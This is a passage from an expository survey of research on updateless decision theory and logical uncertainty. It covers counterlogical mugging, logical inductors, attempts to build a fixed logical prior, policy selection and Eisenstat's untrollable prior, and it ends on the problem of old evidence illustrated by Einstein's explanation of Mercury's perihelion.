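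Another suggestion in the same discussion is for Omega to compare proof lengths. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the digit is odd, there is a proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and also one of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Omega could accept the statement with the shorter proof, since a short proof would presumably follow the agent's reasoning and wouldn't need the digit's true value. A reply points out that this could be unfair to the agent if the true value had a very short proof.

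Researchers disagree about how deep this difficulty is. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, doubt whether there is any satisfactory way to reason about what would follow from a contradictory assumption, or whether such questions are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, call the problem technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from claims that may turn out to be contradictory. An agent also doesn't need a general theory of impossible worlds, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would differ if the agent's algorithm gave a different output, which they think may be easier.

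### Writing a successor

Slepnev's argument for paying avoids most of these questions. In it, an agent that can't compute the digit has to write a program to face Omega in its place. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and its winnings go to the agent. The agent only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent willing to bet on digits of pi at reasonable odds will accept, so it will write a program that pays.

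When the program meets Omega, the digit may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It must still pay, for the sake of a world it can prove impossible. Slepnev finds this startling and asks whether an agent should keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. But an agent that refuses to pay, while wanting any successor it wrote before knowing the digit to pay, lacks reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if, by its own standards, it has no incentive to change how it decides.

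The programmer doesn't want the program to be ignorant in general. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) contrasts Omega's offer with a straight bet on the same digit, for which the program should compute the digit. Suppose the bet wins $10 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. Accepting without computing the digit makes nothing on average, but a program that computes it and accepts only if it is odd makes an average of $5. In counterlogical mugging, a program that computes the digit and uses the result to avoid losses never pays when asked, so it gives up the whole $4,950. Refusing the straight bet when the digit is even doesn't reduce what the program wins when it is odd, but refusing to pay Omega does, because Omega's payment depends on whether the program would pay.

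The successor should therefore compute the digit in both cases but use the answer in only one. An agent that chooses this way is logically updateless, meaning it is updateless about the results of computations as well as about observations.

### Two agents with different goals

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* describes the conflict between the earlier and later agent as a difference in what they want. Before it computes the digit, the agent has to give some weight to worlds that are in fact impossible. Once it knows the digit is even, it no longer accepts the trade-off described in the first section, a loss if the digit is even in exchange for a larger gain if it is odd. Its choices change even though its utility function, which measures how good each outcome is, stays the same, because they also depend on the rate at which it trades one world against another, and that rate has changed.

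The agent therefore has, in effect, different goals before and after it computes the digit. Beforehand, it has the same reason to bind its later self as it would to bind any stranger with different goals who was about to take over its affairs.

Benson-Tilsen doubts that an agent's goals and beliefs can be separated neatly enough to say that its goals never changed, and that it always cared only about the real world and has now learned more about which world that is. An agent's observations always fit many possible worlds, so it must decide how much to sacrifice in one for the sake of another. As noted earlier, its choices don't reveal how much of each world's weight is probability and how much is caring. A commenter on the post calls the result an apparent paradox, because it seems natural to think of these weights as fixed, but an agent that has to learn logical facts can't keep them fixed.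 The commenter even wonders whether maximizing expected utility is the wrong idea.

When the bet is on a coin, updateless choice resolves the conflict. The earlier and later agents use the same weights, so the earlier one has no reason to bind the later one. Of the three meanings of "fixed", this satisfies the one about trade-offs, which stay the same even though the agent learns a lot.

The obvious next step is to do the same for computations, which would require a prior over logical facts that stays fixed as the agent thinks. Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin prior. The next section covers attempts to write one.

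### No earlier prior to go back to

A logical inductor already assigns sensible probabilities to uncomputed digits. It sets them as prices in a market where betting strategies called traders buy and sell sentences, and it receives a growing list of proved sentences. But it may not provide such a prior, because its probabilities at different times aren't related in the way a conditioning agent's are.

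Such an agent can always go back to its prior, which conditioning leaves unchanged. The prior also specifies what would have been likely if the agent had observed something else, which an updateless choice requires.

Benson-Tilsen uses the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi to show how an inductor differs. The example conditions a close relative of the logical inductor on enough of the axioms of arithmetic to define the digit. After 10 steps, the inductor's probability that the digit is 0 is about 50% at best. After 10¹⁰⁰ steps, it is close to 0 or 1, conditional on exactly the same axioms, because some of the traders had time to compute the digit and moved the price. An agent therefore has no piece of evidence it could set aside to recover the old probability. It also gets no sensible answer if it queries a late version of the inductor for the probability it would have given had the computation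 come out the other way.

*Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016) raises the same difficulty for any sequence of probabilities that becomes more logically consistent over time, since the step from one stage to the next isn't a Bayesian update on the new information. An agent could save the inductor's prices from step 10, but the traders had done very little computation by then, so those prices may be badly wrong about the consequences of a complicated policy.

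Leaving out the axioms doesn't help either. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that a powerful inductor of this kind predicts the digits of pi even if nobody tells it that it is doing arithmetic. A short program prints all the digits, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then differs needs a longer program. As with Solomonoff's prior, longer programs get less weight, so the world in which the digit came out the other way gets almost no weight.

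### A bit that the predictor can't see

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, turns this into a precise decision problem. In each round the agent takes either 5 or 10 points. The agent also knows a random bit, 0 or 1. A predictor far more powerful than the agent doesn't know the bit and considers both values equally likely, but it can tell exactly what the agent would do given either value. When the bit is 1, the agent also receives a bonus of 100 points times the 1,000th power of the predictor's probability that the agent would take the 5 *if the bit were 0*. The bonus is therefore close to 100 if the predictor is practically certain that the agent would take the 5, and close to 0 if it has even a slight doubt.

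If the predictor is right about the agent, the four possible policies have these values:

| Policy | Points if the bit is 0 | Points if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 5 on a 0 and 10 on a 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 10 on a 0 and 5 on a 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The best policy gives up 5 points on a 0 to gain 100 on a 1. An agent that uses a logical inductor and knows the bit doesn't learn this policy. When the bit is 1, nothing the agent does now affects what it would have done on a 0, so it takes the 10. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus in that round, so it takes the 10 again. Garrabrant concludes that it ends up taking the 10 almost every time, for an average of about 10 points. An agent that didn't yet know the bit, but knew it would behave like this, would want to commit to taking the 5 on a 0.

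The bits are coin tosses, so arithmetic doesn't settle them. An ordinary updateless agent would solve the problem easily by using its Bayesian prior, under which both values are equally likely, to choose the best row of the table. Garrabrant's agent fails because its beliefs come from a logical inductor, which has no such prior. So an agent that replaces its Bayesian prior with an inductor to handle logical uncertainty can lose the standard solution even for coin tosses.

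Garrabrant admits that the problem looks contrived but says that similar situations happen all the time. Someone who doesn't know a secret may decline to answer questions about it, even though this does them some social harm, so that declining reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players face the same choice, because how they play a weak hand affects how their opponents interpret a strong one.

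### Handing control to a stronger reasoner

An agent can easily prepare for a single counterlogical mugging by writing "pay if Omega asks about this digit" in its instructions. But it can't write such a line for every mathematical question that might matter, because it doesn't know in advance which ones will.

Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why this makes the logical case much harder. In the simple models where updateless choice has an exact definition, the agent is logically omniscient and learns only from observations, so it never becomes more clever than it was at the start. It can choose a complete policy, which lists what to do after each possible series of observations, and it understands what every entry will lead to. Its later selves just look up the entry. Garrabrant suggests that we can view the agent at the beginning of time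 as the only agent.

An agent that learns by computing gets smarter over time. Its earliest self can't hold a policy that covers everything its later selves might prove, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run. A logically updateless agent must therefore hand control to a reasoner stronger than itself, whereas an empirically updateless agent gives its successors a simple policy that it understands. Garrabrant groups this with the problem of how a limited agent, usually a human, can direct a more powerful one, usually an AI.

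To be reflectively stable, the agent would need a single standard to control its decisions throughout its life. It would have to be able to follow that standard early on, with very little computing power, and keep following it later, with a great deal. The early agent's prior is the natural candidate, but the late agent has to apply it to questions the early agent could never have considered.

### Whether an impossible world is worth anything

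An agent could avoid all this trouble if it had no reason to keep caring about worlds it has proved impossible. The clearest exchange about whether it has such a reason is in the discussion of a puzzle about a bargain.

Wei Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, imagines an agent that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore put it in charge of a universe that can hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have put a staple maximizer in charge of a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The agent checks the digit and finds that it is odd. The staple maximizer then asks for control. It argues that both of them would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit, since swapping gave the paperclip maximizer an even chance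 of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

One commenter argues for keeping control. By observing a coin, the agent learns only where it is among the possible worlds, and the worlds in which the coin landed the other way still exist and matter, whereas by calculating a digit it learns which worlds exist. On this view, the world with an even digit doesn't exist and has no value, so the staple maximizer has nothing to offer and the paperclip maximizer can take everything.

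This position is sensible and explains why paying seems much odder for a digit than for a coin. But it relies on the coin's other outcome existing somewhere, and Nesov made his coin deterministic to rule that out. Someone who would pay when the bet is on that coin needs another reason to refuse when it is on the digit. One possible reason is that a different coin toss involves no contradiction, while a different digit does. The dispute is over whether that should matter to an agent that couldn't find the contradiction when it made its plans.

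The other reply is the successor argument again. Suppose Omega explains the situation before the agent can compute the digit, and offers to replace the agent with one that would hand over control. Accepting gives the agent an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. What decision theory would turn that down? The commenter who had argued for keeping control changed their mind several times and ended up confused about the problem. It seemed most wrong to them that learning the digit made things worse whatever the digit was, because it destroyed the incentive to cooperate.

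Another commenter defends paying on the grounds that about half of all such digits are favourable, so a policy of paying does well across all the digits that Omega might use. The reply is that the puzzle was about one digit, and if there are real games with other digits, the puzzle should mention them. A later section considers a version of the bet that the agent plays repeatedly.

The successor argument also depends on treating uncertainty about a digit as an ordinary probability that an agent can bet with. One version of the argument in the same discussion ends with the concession that it may show only that this treatment is strange. As the first section explained, giving a digit a probability of one half already breaks the usual axioms. But an agent that rejected this treatment and declined all bets on uncomputed facts could hardly act.

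A middle position is to be updateless about observations but update on computations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when Omega uses a coin. However, it loses money in counterlogical mugging and would rewrite itself if it foresaw the game in time. How much that matters depends on how often real situations, such as bargaining between agents that can predict each other, have the same structure.

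If the agent should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit, Wei Dai asks, should it also honour one it would have made without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2? A comment under Slepnev's post suggests that an agent that already knew such a simple fact when it made its plans would never have agreed to pay. Benson-Tilsen also sees no harm in building some logical facts into an agent's prior. The agent will refuse to pay on bets about those facts, but it always would have, so it can conflict with its earlier self only over facts it learns later.

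## Attempts to write a logical prior that stays fixed

Benson-Tilsen lists three requirements for a thin prior. The agent should be able to compute the prior more precisely without the prior absorbing logical facts, which would mean assigning less probability to worlds that violate them. The prior must also assign sensible probabilities to the outcomes of different policies, because the agent will use it to choose a policy. Finally, the agent must still be able to act on the results of later computations, since the world is too complicated to handle without them.

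These requirements conflict, a problem Benson-Tilsen poses as "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" A policy's consequences are often logical facts that take a long computation to settle, so a prior that contains no such facts is a poor guide for choosing policies.

In ordinary probability theory, someone who knows only that a die has six faces can assign each face a probability of one sixth. This is the maximum entropy distribution, which fits the available information and adds nothing to it. A thin prior would do the same for the results of computations, but it is unclear what "adding nothing" means there.

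It is also unclear how the agent should use the results of computations. The simplest design is a single fixed distribution that the agent conditions on each result. Benson-Tilsen also allows a looser design, a rule that takes any list of results, true or false, and returns a best guess about a world in which the computations had those results. The two designs can give different answers, just as learning that a barometer's needle has dropped makes a storm more likely, while supposing that somebody pushes it down doesn't.

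A *small* prior is easier to get. An agent could compute a finite set of beliefs once and use them to choose which computations to run next, and the results would determine what happens after that. Benson-Tilsen credits roughly this idea to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Such an agent is probably reflectively stable, and its prior never changes. But its designers can say only that it does whatever looked best at one early moment. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if it contained enough information for the agent to learn from later computations and if people understood it well. Christiano comments that a solution ought to exist if the prior only has to avoid being actively bad.

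### A market without axioms

In *Universal Inductors*, Garrabrant proposes running a logical inductor's market without giving it any proved sentences. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of zeros and ones, and it is not tied to any theory. To get probabilities for arithmetic, the agent lets each position in the string stand for a sentence and conditions on the axioms of arithmetic. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for arithmetic. The inductor is called universal because conditioning on the axioms of set theory instead gives a logical inductor for set theory.

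A universal inductor looks promising as a fixed prior. It is a proper probability distribution at every stage, so its conditional probabilities always make sense, whereas an ordinary inductor's prices become fully coherent only in the limit. A universal inductor also gives every finite string a positive probability, and logical facts seem to stay out of the prior until the agent conditions on them.

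The market in the earlier example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi was a universal inductor, and its traders computed the digit themselves. A universal inductor's definition is therefore fixed, but its numbers and trade-offs both change. It fails as a thin prior because it keeps all of a logical inductor's ability to learn.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) works out what a very advanced universal inductor would do in counterlogical mugging. If a distant binary digit of pi is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid the $1 had the digit been 0. To find out what the agent would have done, Omega shows a copy of the agent a 0. But the agent has seen enough earlier digits to be nearly certain of the distant one, whatever Omega shows it.

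Suppose the digit is 1. A policy of paying if the digit is 0 is worth almost $2 to the agent, because the agent is almost sure that it will never have to pay. It adopts the policy, Omega's copy pays, and the agent collects. If the digit is 0, the same policy costs about $1, so the agent refuses. The agent therefore collects whenever the digit is 1 and never pays, which is the best possible result.

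That seems too good. If the digit had been different, the agent's own calculation of it would presumably have been different too, so Omega ought to alter both. But traders compute pi in many ways. Some use textbook algorithms, while others use algorithms nobody has invented yet, work on encrypted numbers, estimate digits by random sampling, or constantly check themselves and report an error if anything has changed. Omega would have to alter all of mathematics to keep the counterfactual consistent.

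Omega could alter only the calculations it recognises. Suppose again that the digit is 1, and that there are two inductors. In the first, traders that compute pi in disguised ways hold most of the money. Omega's changes miss them, so the copy still expects a 1, pays on the 0, and earns the agent $2. In the second, the rich traders use plain methods. Omega's changes make that copy expect a 0, so it refuses to pay and the agent gets nothing. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls the problem unfair because Omega rewards the agents for how they calculate. It concludes that such problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds.

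This weakens the case for a thin prior, but some of the instability remains. An agent that knows how Omega will alter the copy still does best by rewriting itself to pay exactly when its probabilities show signs of tampering.

The same post has a more practical suggestion about when to stop learning. Suppose an agent faces the $2 and $1 bet on a random bit and can first look at a hint that matches the bit 75% of the time. Paying regardless of the hint is worth

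½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

If the agent pays only when the hint is 1, it averages

½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) + ½ × $0 = $0.625

So the agent should look at the hint first and then choose its policy. This works only if Omega keeps the hint the same when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega would change the hint along with the bit, the agent should choose before it looks. In general, the agent should learn everything the predictor will hold fixed and then commit to a policy. The supporting proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors. An agent also may not know what the predictor will hold fixed.

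### Letting early beliefs choose how to use later ones

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) builds an agent around such a stopping point. When it faces problem n, the agent first runs a logical inductor to an early stage, f(n), where f grows much more slowly than n. It uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy, which here means a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an action. It then runs the inductor to stage n and gives those prices to the chosen program.

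In counterlogical mugging, the early prices still make the digit about equally likely to be odd or even, so the best program by those prices pays regardless of the later prices. If Omega instead offers a straight bet on the digit, the best program by the early prices reads the later price and accepts only if the digit is odd. The agent computes the digit in both cases but uses it only in the straight bet, which is consistent with the successor argument. Most good policies are short and leave the hard thinking to the later stage. For example, in a game where two players each choose whether to cooperate, a program might cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the one the later prices give for the other player cooperating.

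The agent can't consider every possible program at once, so it chooses from a growing list of candidates. If the list grew too fast, most of the early estimates would be poor, and choosing the program with the highest estimate would tend to select an overrated one. Demski therefore lengthens the list slowly enough that traders can profit by betting against the top group whenever it is overrated.

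Policy selection keeps the trade-offs fixed within a single problem. Even after the agent has computed the digit, it still uses the rate at which the early stage would exchange money in the even world for money in the odd world. But f(n) grows from one problem to the next. A digit that is too hard for the early stage in problem 1,000 may be easy for it in problem one billion, and the agent then refuses to pay on that digit.

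The outcome depends on f. If the early stage runs for too long, it already knows the digit and the agent refuses. In a variant from the same post, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but planting is better for it than never existing, so it should plant them. But if the early stage already has sensory data or axioms from which it can infer that it exists, planting seems only to make the agent worse off.

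Stopping too early is just as bad, because the prices haven't settled and the agent may lock in a terrible policy. In the earlier post *Predictable Exploration*, Demski wanted the agent to make each decision at the earliest stage where it could do so sensibly, but it wasn't clear what "sensibly" should mean. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in more counterlogical muggings, but the agent takes longer to reach reasonable policies and has to take wilder possibilities seriously. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes the method as a dirty trick that offers no guidance about f.

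In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski asks how much an agent should know about prime numbers before it accepts a bet on whether a large number is prime. An example with invented figures shows how awkward this question is. Suppose Omega picks a 100-digit number at random. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the number isn't prime, and pays it $10,000 if the number is prime and the agent would have paid the $100 otherwise. About one in 230 such numbers is prime, and as before, paying is worthwhile if the probability that the number is prime is above 1/101.

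| What the agent has checked | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1/230 | −$56 |
| It isn't divisible by 2 | About 1/115 | −$12 |
| It isn't divisible by 2 or 3 | About 1/77 | +$32 |
| A full test shows it isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

An agent refuses to pay if it chooses its policy after the first check, but pays if it chooses after checking for 3. The mathematics does not make either point the right place to stop.

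One suggestion under *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* is to add levels, so that a very early stage decides how to use an early stage, which decides how to use a late one. This gives some extra protection against learning too much, but the very early stage is more likely to make silly decisions, and somebody still has to choose how fast f grows. Another reply recommends following human intuitions about which facts to ignore. It warns that an AI could hand control to beings that people don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

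At least one problem seems to remain whatever f is. Suppose an agent occasionally acts at random, as an experiment, to learn what its options lead to. It wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment, so crossing deliberately is safe. If the agent could prove the claim "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would blow up. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any claim that provably follows from its own provability can itself be proved. The agent therefore proves the claim and stops crossing except as an experiment. A small f delays this, but as long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail but was fairly sure of it.

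### Two types of updatelessness

An agent needs a fixed prior for only some of the problems in which updateless choice helps. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates these problems by who gets the benefit. In an all-upside problem, the agent gains in the situation it is in. In a mixed-upside problem such as counterfactual mugging, the agent loses and the gain goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists.

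In a standard all-upside problem, an agent faces a predictor with less computing power. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and a second box always holds $1,000. The agent can simulate the predictor to find out what is in the closed box. Once it knows, taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty. Policy selection avoids this outcome if its early stage is simple enough for the predictor to follow. At that stage the agent chooses to take only the closed box, the predictor works this out, and the agent gets the $1,000,000.

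In that case the agent does better whatever the exact probabilities are. But whether to pay Omega depends entirely on the prior, and with logical uncertainty it is unclear which prior an agent has. Demski suggests using different methods for the two kinds of problem, with strong guarantees for all-upside problems and weaker ones for mixed-upside problems. One commenter doubts this distinction because in both kinds the gain goes to a different possible self. In the commenter's view, the box problem differs because the agent's choice can rule out the world it seemed to be in.

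Another commenter objects that this gives up too much. By the successor argument, an agent that refuses to pay Omega would want to replace its decision procedure. The commenter concludes that studying such a procedure is a waste of time, because an AI won't keep it for long. Demski replies that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical induction. If so, researchers may have to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

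The discussion also raises the problem that an agent may be unable to tell when a digit is hard. If the agent searches only short proofs and the digit takes a long one, it can't prove the digit's value or that the digit is hard. For all it can prove, the predictor might settle the digit quickly and then pay everyone, since anything follows from a contradiction. In the commenter's formal version the agent does pay, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Demski thinks a logical inductor would do better because it could guess from experience that a digit is hard. That seems right, and it is a reason to run the early stage long enough to gain some experience.

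### A prior that a selective prover can't push around

Another approach keeps ordinary conditioning. The agent starts with a computable prior over mathematical sentences and conditions on each sentence that somebody proves. It can then always go back to its prior. But *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push such an agent's beliefs up and down at will, without saying anything false.

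For example, the agent might think a sentence φ is 50% likely. The prover looks for a theorem ψ that the agent thinks is at most 50% likely if φ is true. It then proves "if φ then ψ", which is true because ψ is a theorem. When the agent conditions on this, it rules out the cases where φ is true and ψ is false, which make up at least half of φ's probability. The cases where φ is false all remain, so the odds of φ fall from 1:1 to 1:2 or lower.

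The prover can repeat this with new theorems. After ten rounds the probability of φ is at most 1/1,025, and after twenty it is at most about one in a million. The prover can raise it again by doing the same to the negation of φ. If φ is never proved or disproved, its probability can swing between values near 0 and values near 1 forever.

A suitable ψ always exists. If the agent gave every theorem a probability above one half conditional on φ, it would give every refutable sentence a probability below one half, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could then use these probabilities to distinguish provable sentences from refutable ones. No program can do that, even if it is allowed to give any answer for sentences that are neither.

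Something similar happens to real mathematicians. The Banach–Tarski theorem shows that, given the axiom of choice, one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. Learning this may make people less confident in the axiom of choice. Demski worries less about hostile provers than about agents that mislead themselves by happening to look at proofs in a bad order. If somebody eventually proves or refutes a sentence, the agent's probability for it does end up at 1 or 0, but it can be badly wrong until then.

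Someone at MIRI suggested that the real fault is ignoring how the evidence was chosen. A person who sees only red balls come out of a ball pit should conclude less about the pit if somebody is picking red ones on purpose. Sam Eisenstat's prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018), includes a very simple model of where proofs come from.

Eisenstat starts from Demski's 2012 prior over random theories but uses a simpler test for contradictions, based only on propositional logic. Each sentence φ has a positive probability μ(φ) of coming up on any one draw. Eisenstat treats the list of sentences kept as the order in which truths are announced. When somebody proves a sentence, the agent conditions on that sentence having come next in the list.

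That change limits how far the selective prover can move the probability of φ. Whatever the agent has already heard, φ could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(φ) until the announcements settle it. Its negation could also come next, so until then the probability is at most 1 − μ(not φ). If both weights are 1/1,000, no series of proofs that leaves φ unsettled can push its probability below 0.1% or above 99.9%. For a long sentence with tiny weights, these limits are very loose, and the prover can still move the probability a lot.

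The agent's beliefs also eventually settle, even about sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. After enough announcements, new ones stop revealing connections between the undecided sentences that carry most of the weight. The final probabilities depend only on which sentences the agent hears, not their order. If the agent eventually hears every theorem of Peano arithmetic, these probabilities form a coherent distribution over the ways of completing arithmetic.

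This comes closer to a thin prior than universal inductors do. A computer can check the logic of "and", "or" and "not" mechanically, so it can calculate the prior to any desired accuracy with a known margin of error, which is impossible for Solomonoff's prior. More computation only makes the result more precise. The agent accounts for logical facts beyond that simple logic by conditioning on them, and the original prior remains available afterwards. Both the prior's definition and its probabilities are fixed, and an agent that chose its whole policy by this prior would have fixed trade-offs too.

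The drawback is that the prior contains almost no mathematics. Before the agent has heard any proofs, "2 + 2 = 5" is just another sentence that might appear on the list. An agent that chose its policy at that point would make sacrifices for worlds where that sentence appeared, and would know little about what any policy would lead to. It could wait until it had heard some proofs, but then it would have to decide how many, which is the problem of choosing f again.

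It is also uncertain how well the new prior can learn. A logical inductor learns patterns that efficient traders can spot. For example, if 90% of some family of claims are true and no efficient method can predict which, it learns to give about 90% to the next one. It also comes to trust its future beliefs over its present ones. Eisenstat's proofs establish neither property for the new prior, and they give no useful rate at which its beliefs settle. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski still calls logical induction the "gold standard" and hopes that further work on simple sampling processes will recover more of its properties.

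### Asking an early market a late question

Even an agent that knows when to freeze its beliefs will later meet questions that those beliefs never covered, and it can't plan for all of them in advance. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts, the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor (2024) counts the possible policies. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 situations and has 2¹⁰²³ policies to compare, a number with more than 300 digits. The agent also needs to know how its environment reacts to each policy. In practice, that knowledge would take a great deal of computation to get, though updateless agents are usually described as if it were part of their prior.

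Diffractor therefore wants early beliefs to work like a program that a later self can run on a new question. This seems to let in new computation, so the running time has to be small. Diffractor makes it proportional to the length of the question, since any stricter limit would hardly leave time to read the question. That allows about 12 units of time for the trillionth digit of pi and about 15 for the quadrillionth, which is far too little to compute either digit, so the agent still pays Omega.

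The rule also gives sensible answers in easier cases. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell as soon as it hears the number, so it keeps its money. If Omega identifies the billionth digit of pi by saying "one plus one plus one" for several months, the agent has time to compute the digit while it listens, so it also keeps its money.

An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions in this way. Its traders may look at any price before they bet on any other, so finding one price means working out the whole market. In Diffractor's alternative, traders start with the shortest sentences and carry their money on to longer ones. When they bet on a sentence, they may look only at the prices of sentences of the same length or shorter, from the same day or earlier. The price of any sentence on any day then depends on a finite number of other prices. On day one million,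 an agent can calculate the price the day-10 market would have given a sentence that nobody had considered by day 10. It gets the same price whenever it does the calculation, so the early prices are fixed.

This again limits learning, because a trader can't use the price of a long sentence to correct the price of a short one. The market might give a plan a low probability of going well, then give it a high probability when somebody asks about a particular scenario, but the second estimate can't be used to correct the first. The market's prices for very long sentences may also be worthless. A trader who saves money for high floors waits a very long time to get it back, so it can rarely afford to correct prices there. Diffractor is confident that, for any fixed multiple of n, the market will eventually have good prices on day n for sentences up to that length. For much longer sentences, good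 prices may appear only on rare days.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* also addresses the choice of date, but case by case rather than with a single function f. The agent should consult its most recent earlier self that could still have made a commitment and didn't yet know how things would turn out. For a bet on a digit of pi, that is the self just before it computed the digit. A still earlier self would have preferred to learn more before committing. The trade-offs are only partly fixed, because the agent also weighs the earlier self's wishes against what it knows now. For example, it may break a promise made when one life seemed to be at stake if it later learns that the whole world is at stake.

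Diffractor could not get a logical inductor to work inside the full decision procedure. The series was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its page listed only five in December 2025.

### What a fixed prior would buy

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, assume a fixed prior and ask whether an agent with one would want to modify itself. They prove that if the agent uses the prior to choose its whole policy at once, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how it reaches its decisions. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that counterlogical mugging violates this assumption.

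Demski and colleagues don't find the result very satisfying. The agent makes only one big choice, so it has no later decision to trust. The proof therefore doesn't address the delegation problem described earlier, in which an agent must trust a later self that has done more thinking.

An agent that decides one situation at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. Demski and colleagues prove that this kind of agent is also stable, but only by assuming that such coordination failures never arise, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable.

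The choice of prior matters even more when several agents interact. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes a trade-off in which an agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to other agents, but some of them may exploit that dependence. Soto argues that any rule for when to allow this dependence must rely on the agent's beliefs, and the agent has to decide before it has done the thinking that would improve those beliefs. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore commit to incompatible policies, and neither will be willing to reconsider.

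## Mercury's orbit and a theory nobody had thought of

A bettor on a digit of pi can list all the possible answers before doing any calculation. Scientists are often in a worse position, because the right answer may be a theory nobody has thought of yet. The standard example is Einstein's general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

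Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for most of this movement. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported a remainder that Newton's theory of gravity didn't explain, and later work put it at about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) a century. One suggested explanation was an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit. *The problem of old evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, recounts that nobody could confirm it.

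In November 1915 Einstein calculated that his new theory shifts Mercury's perihelion by about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the about 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. The calculation uses the Sun's mass, the speed of light, and the size and shape of the orbit, all of which astronomers already knew. Einstein became more confident in the theory without any new observation.

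In 1900 nobody thought general relativity was improbable, or impossible. Nobody gave it any probability at all.

### Evidence that everyone already has

The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) that conditioning can't explain Einstein's reaction. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, quotes the argument and tries to answer it. Let E be the anomaly and T the new theory. By 1915 everyone was certain of E, so P(E) was 1. A certain fact stays certain on the supposition that T is true, so P(E | T) was also 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

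P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

and the anomaly gives the theory no support. Glymour called this absurd, since scientists argue from old evidence all the time. Copernicus relied on observations going back millennia, and Newton relied on laws of planetary motion that Kepler had already established. The difficulty is known as the problem of old evidence.

We can still call the anomaly good evidence for relativity today, because learning of it would have raised our confidence if we hadn't already known about it. But that doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence went up in 1915, when he already knew about it. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned a logical fact, that T implies E. A logically omniscient agent would have seen this as soon as it considered T, so its first probability for T would have taken the anomaly into account.

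Garber accepts that old evidence sometimes adds nothing. If a scientist builds a theory to fit some fact, and knows all along that it will, the fit shouldn't make the scientist more confident. But Einstein couldn't take it for granted that his theory would give 43 arcseconds, because in 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had done the same calculation for an earlier version and got 18.

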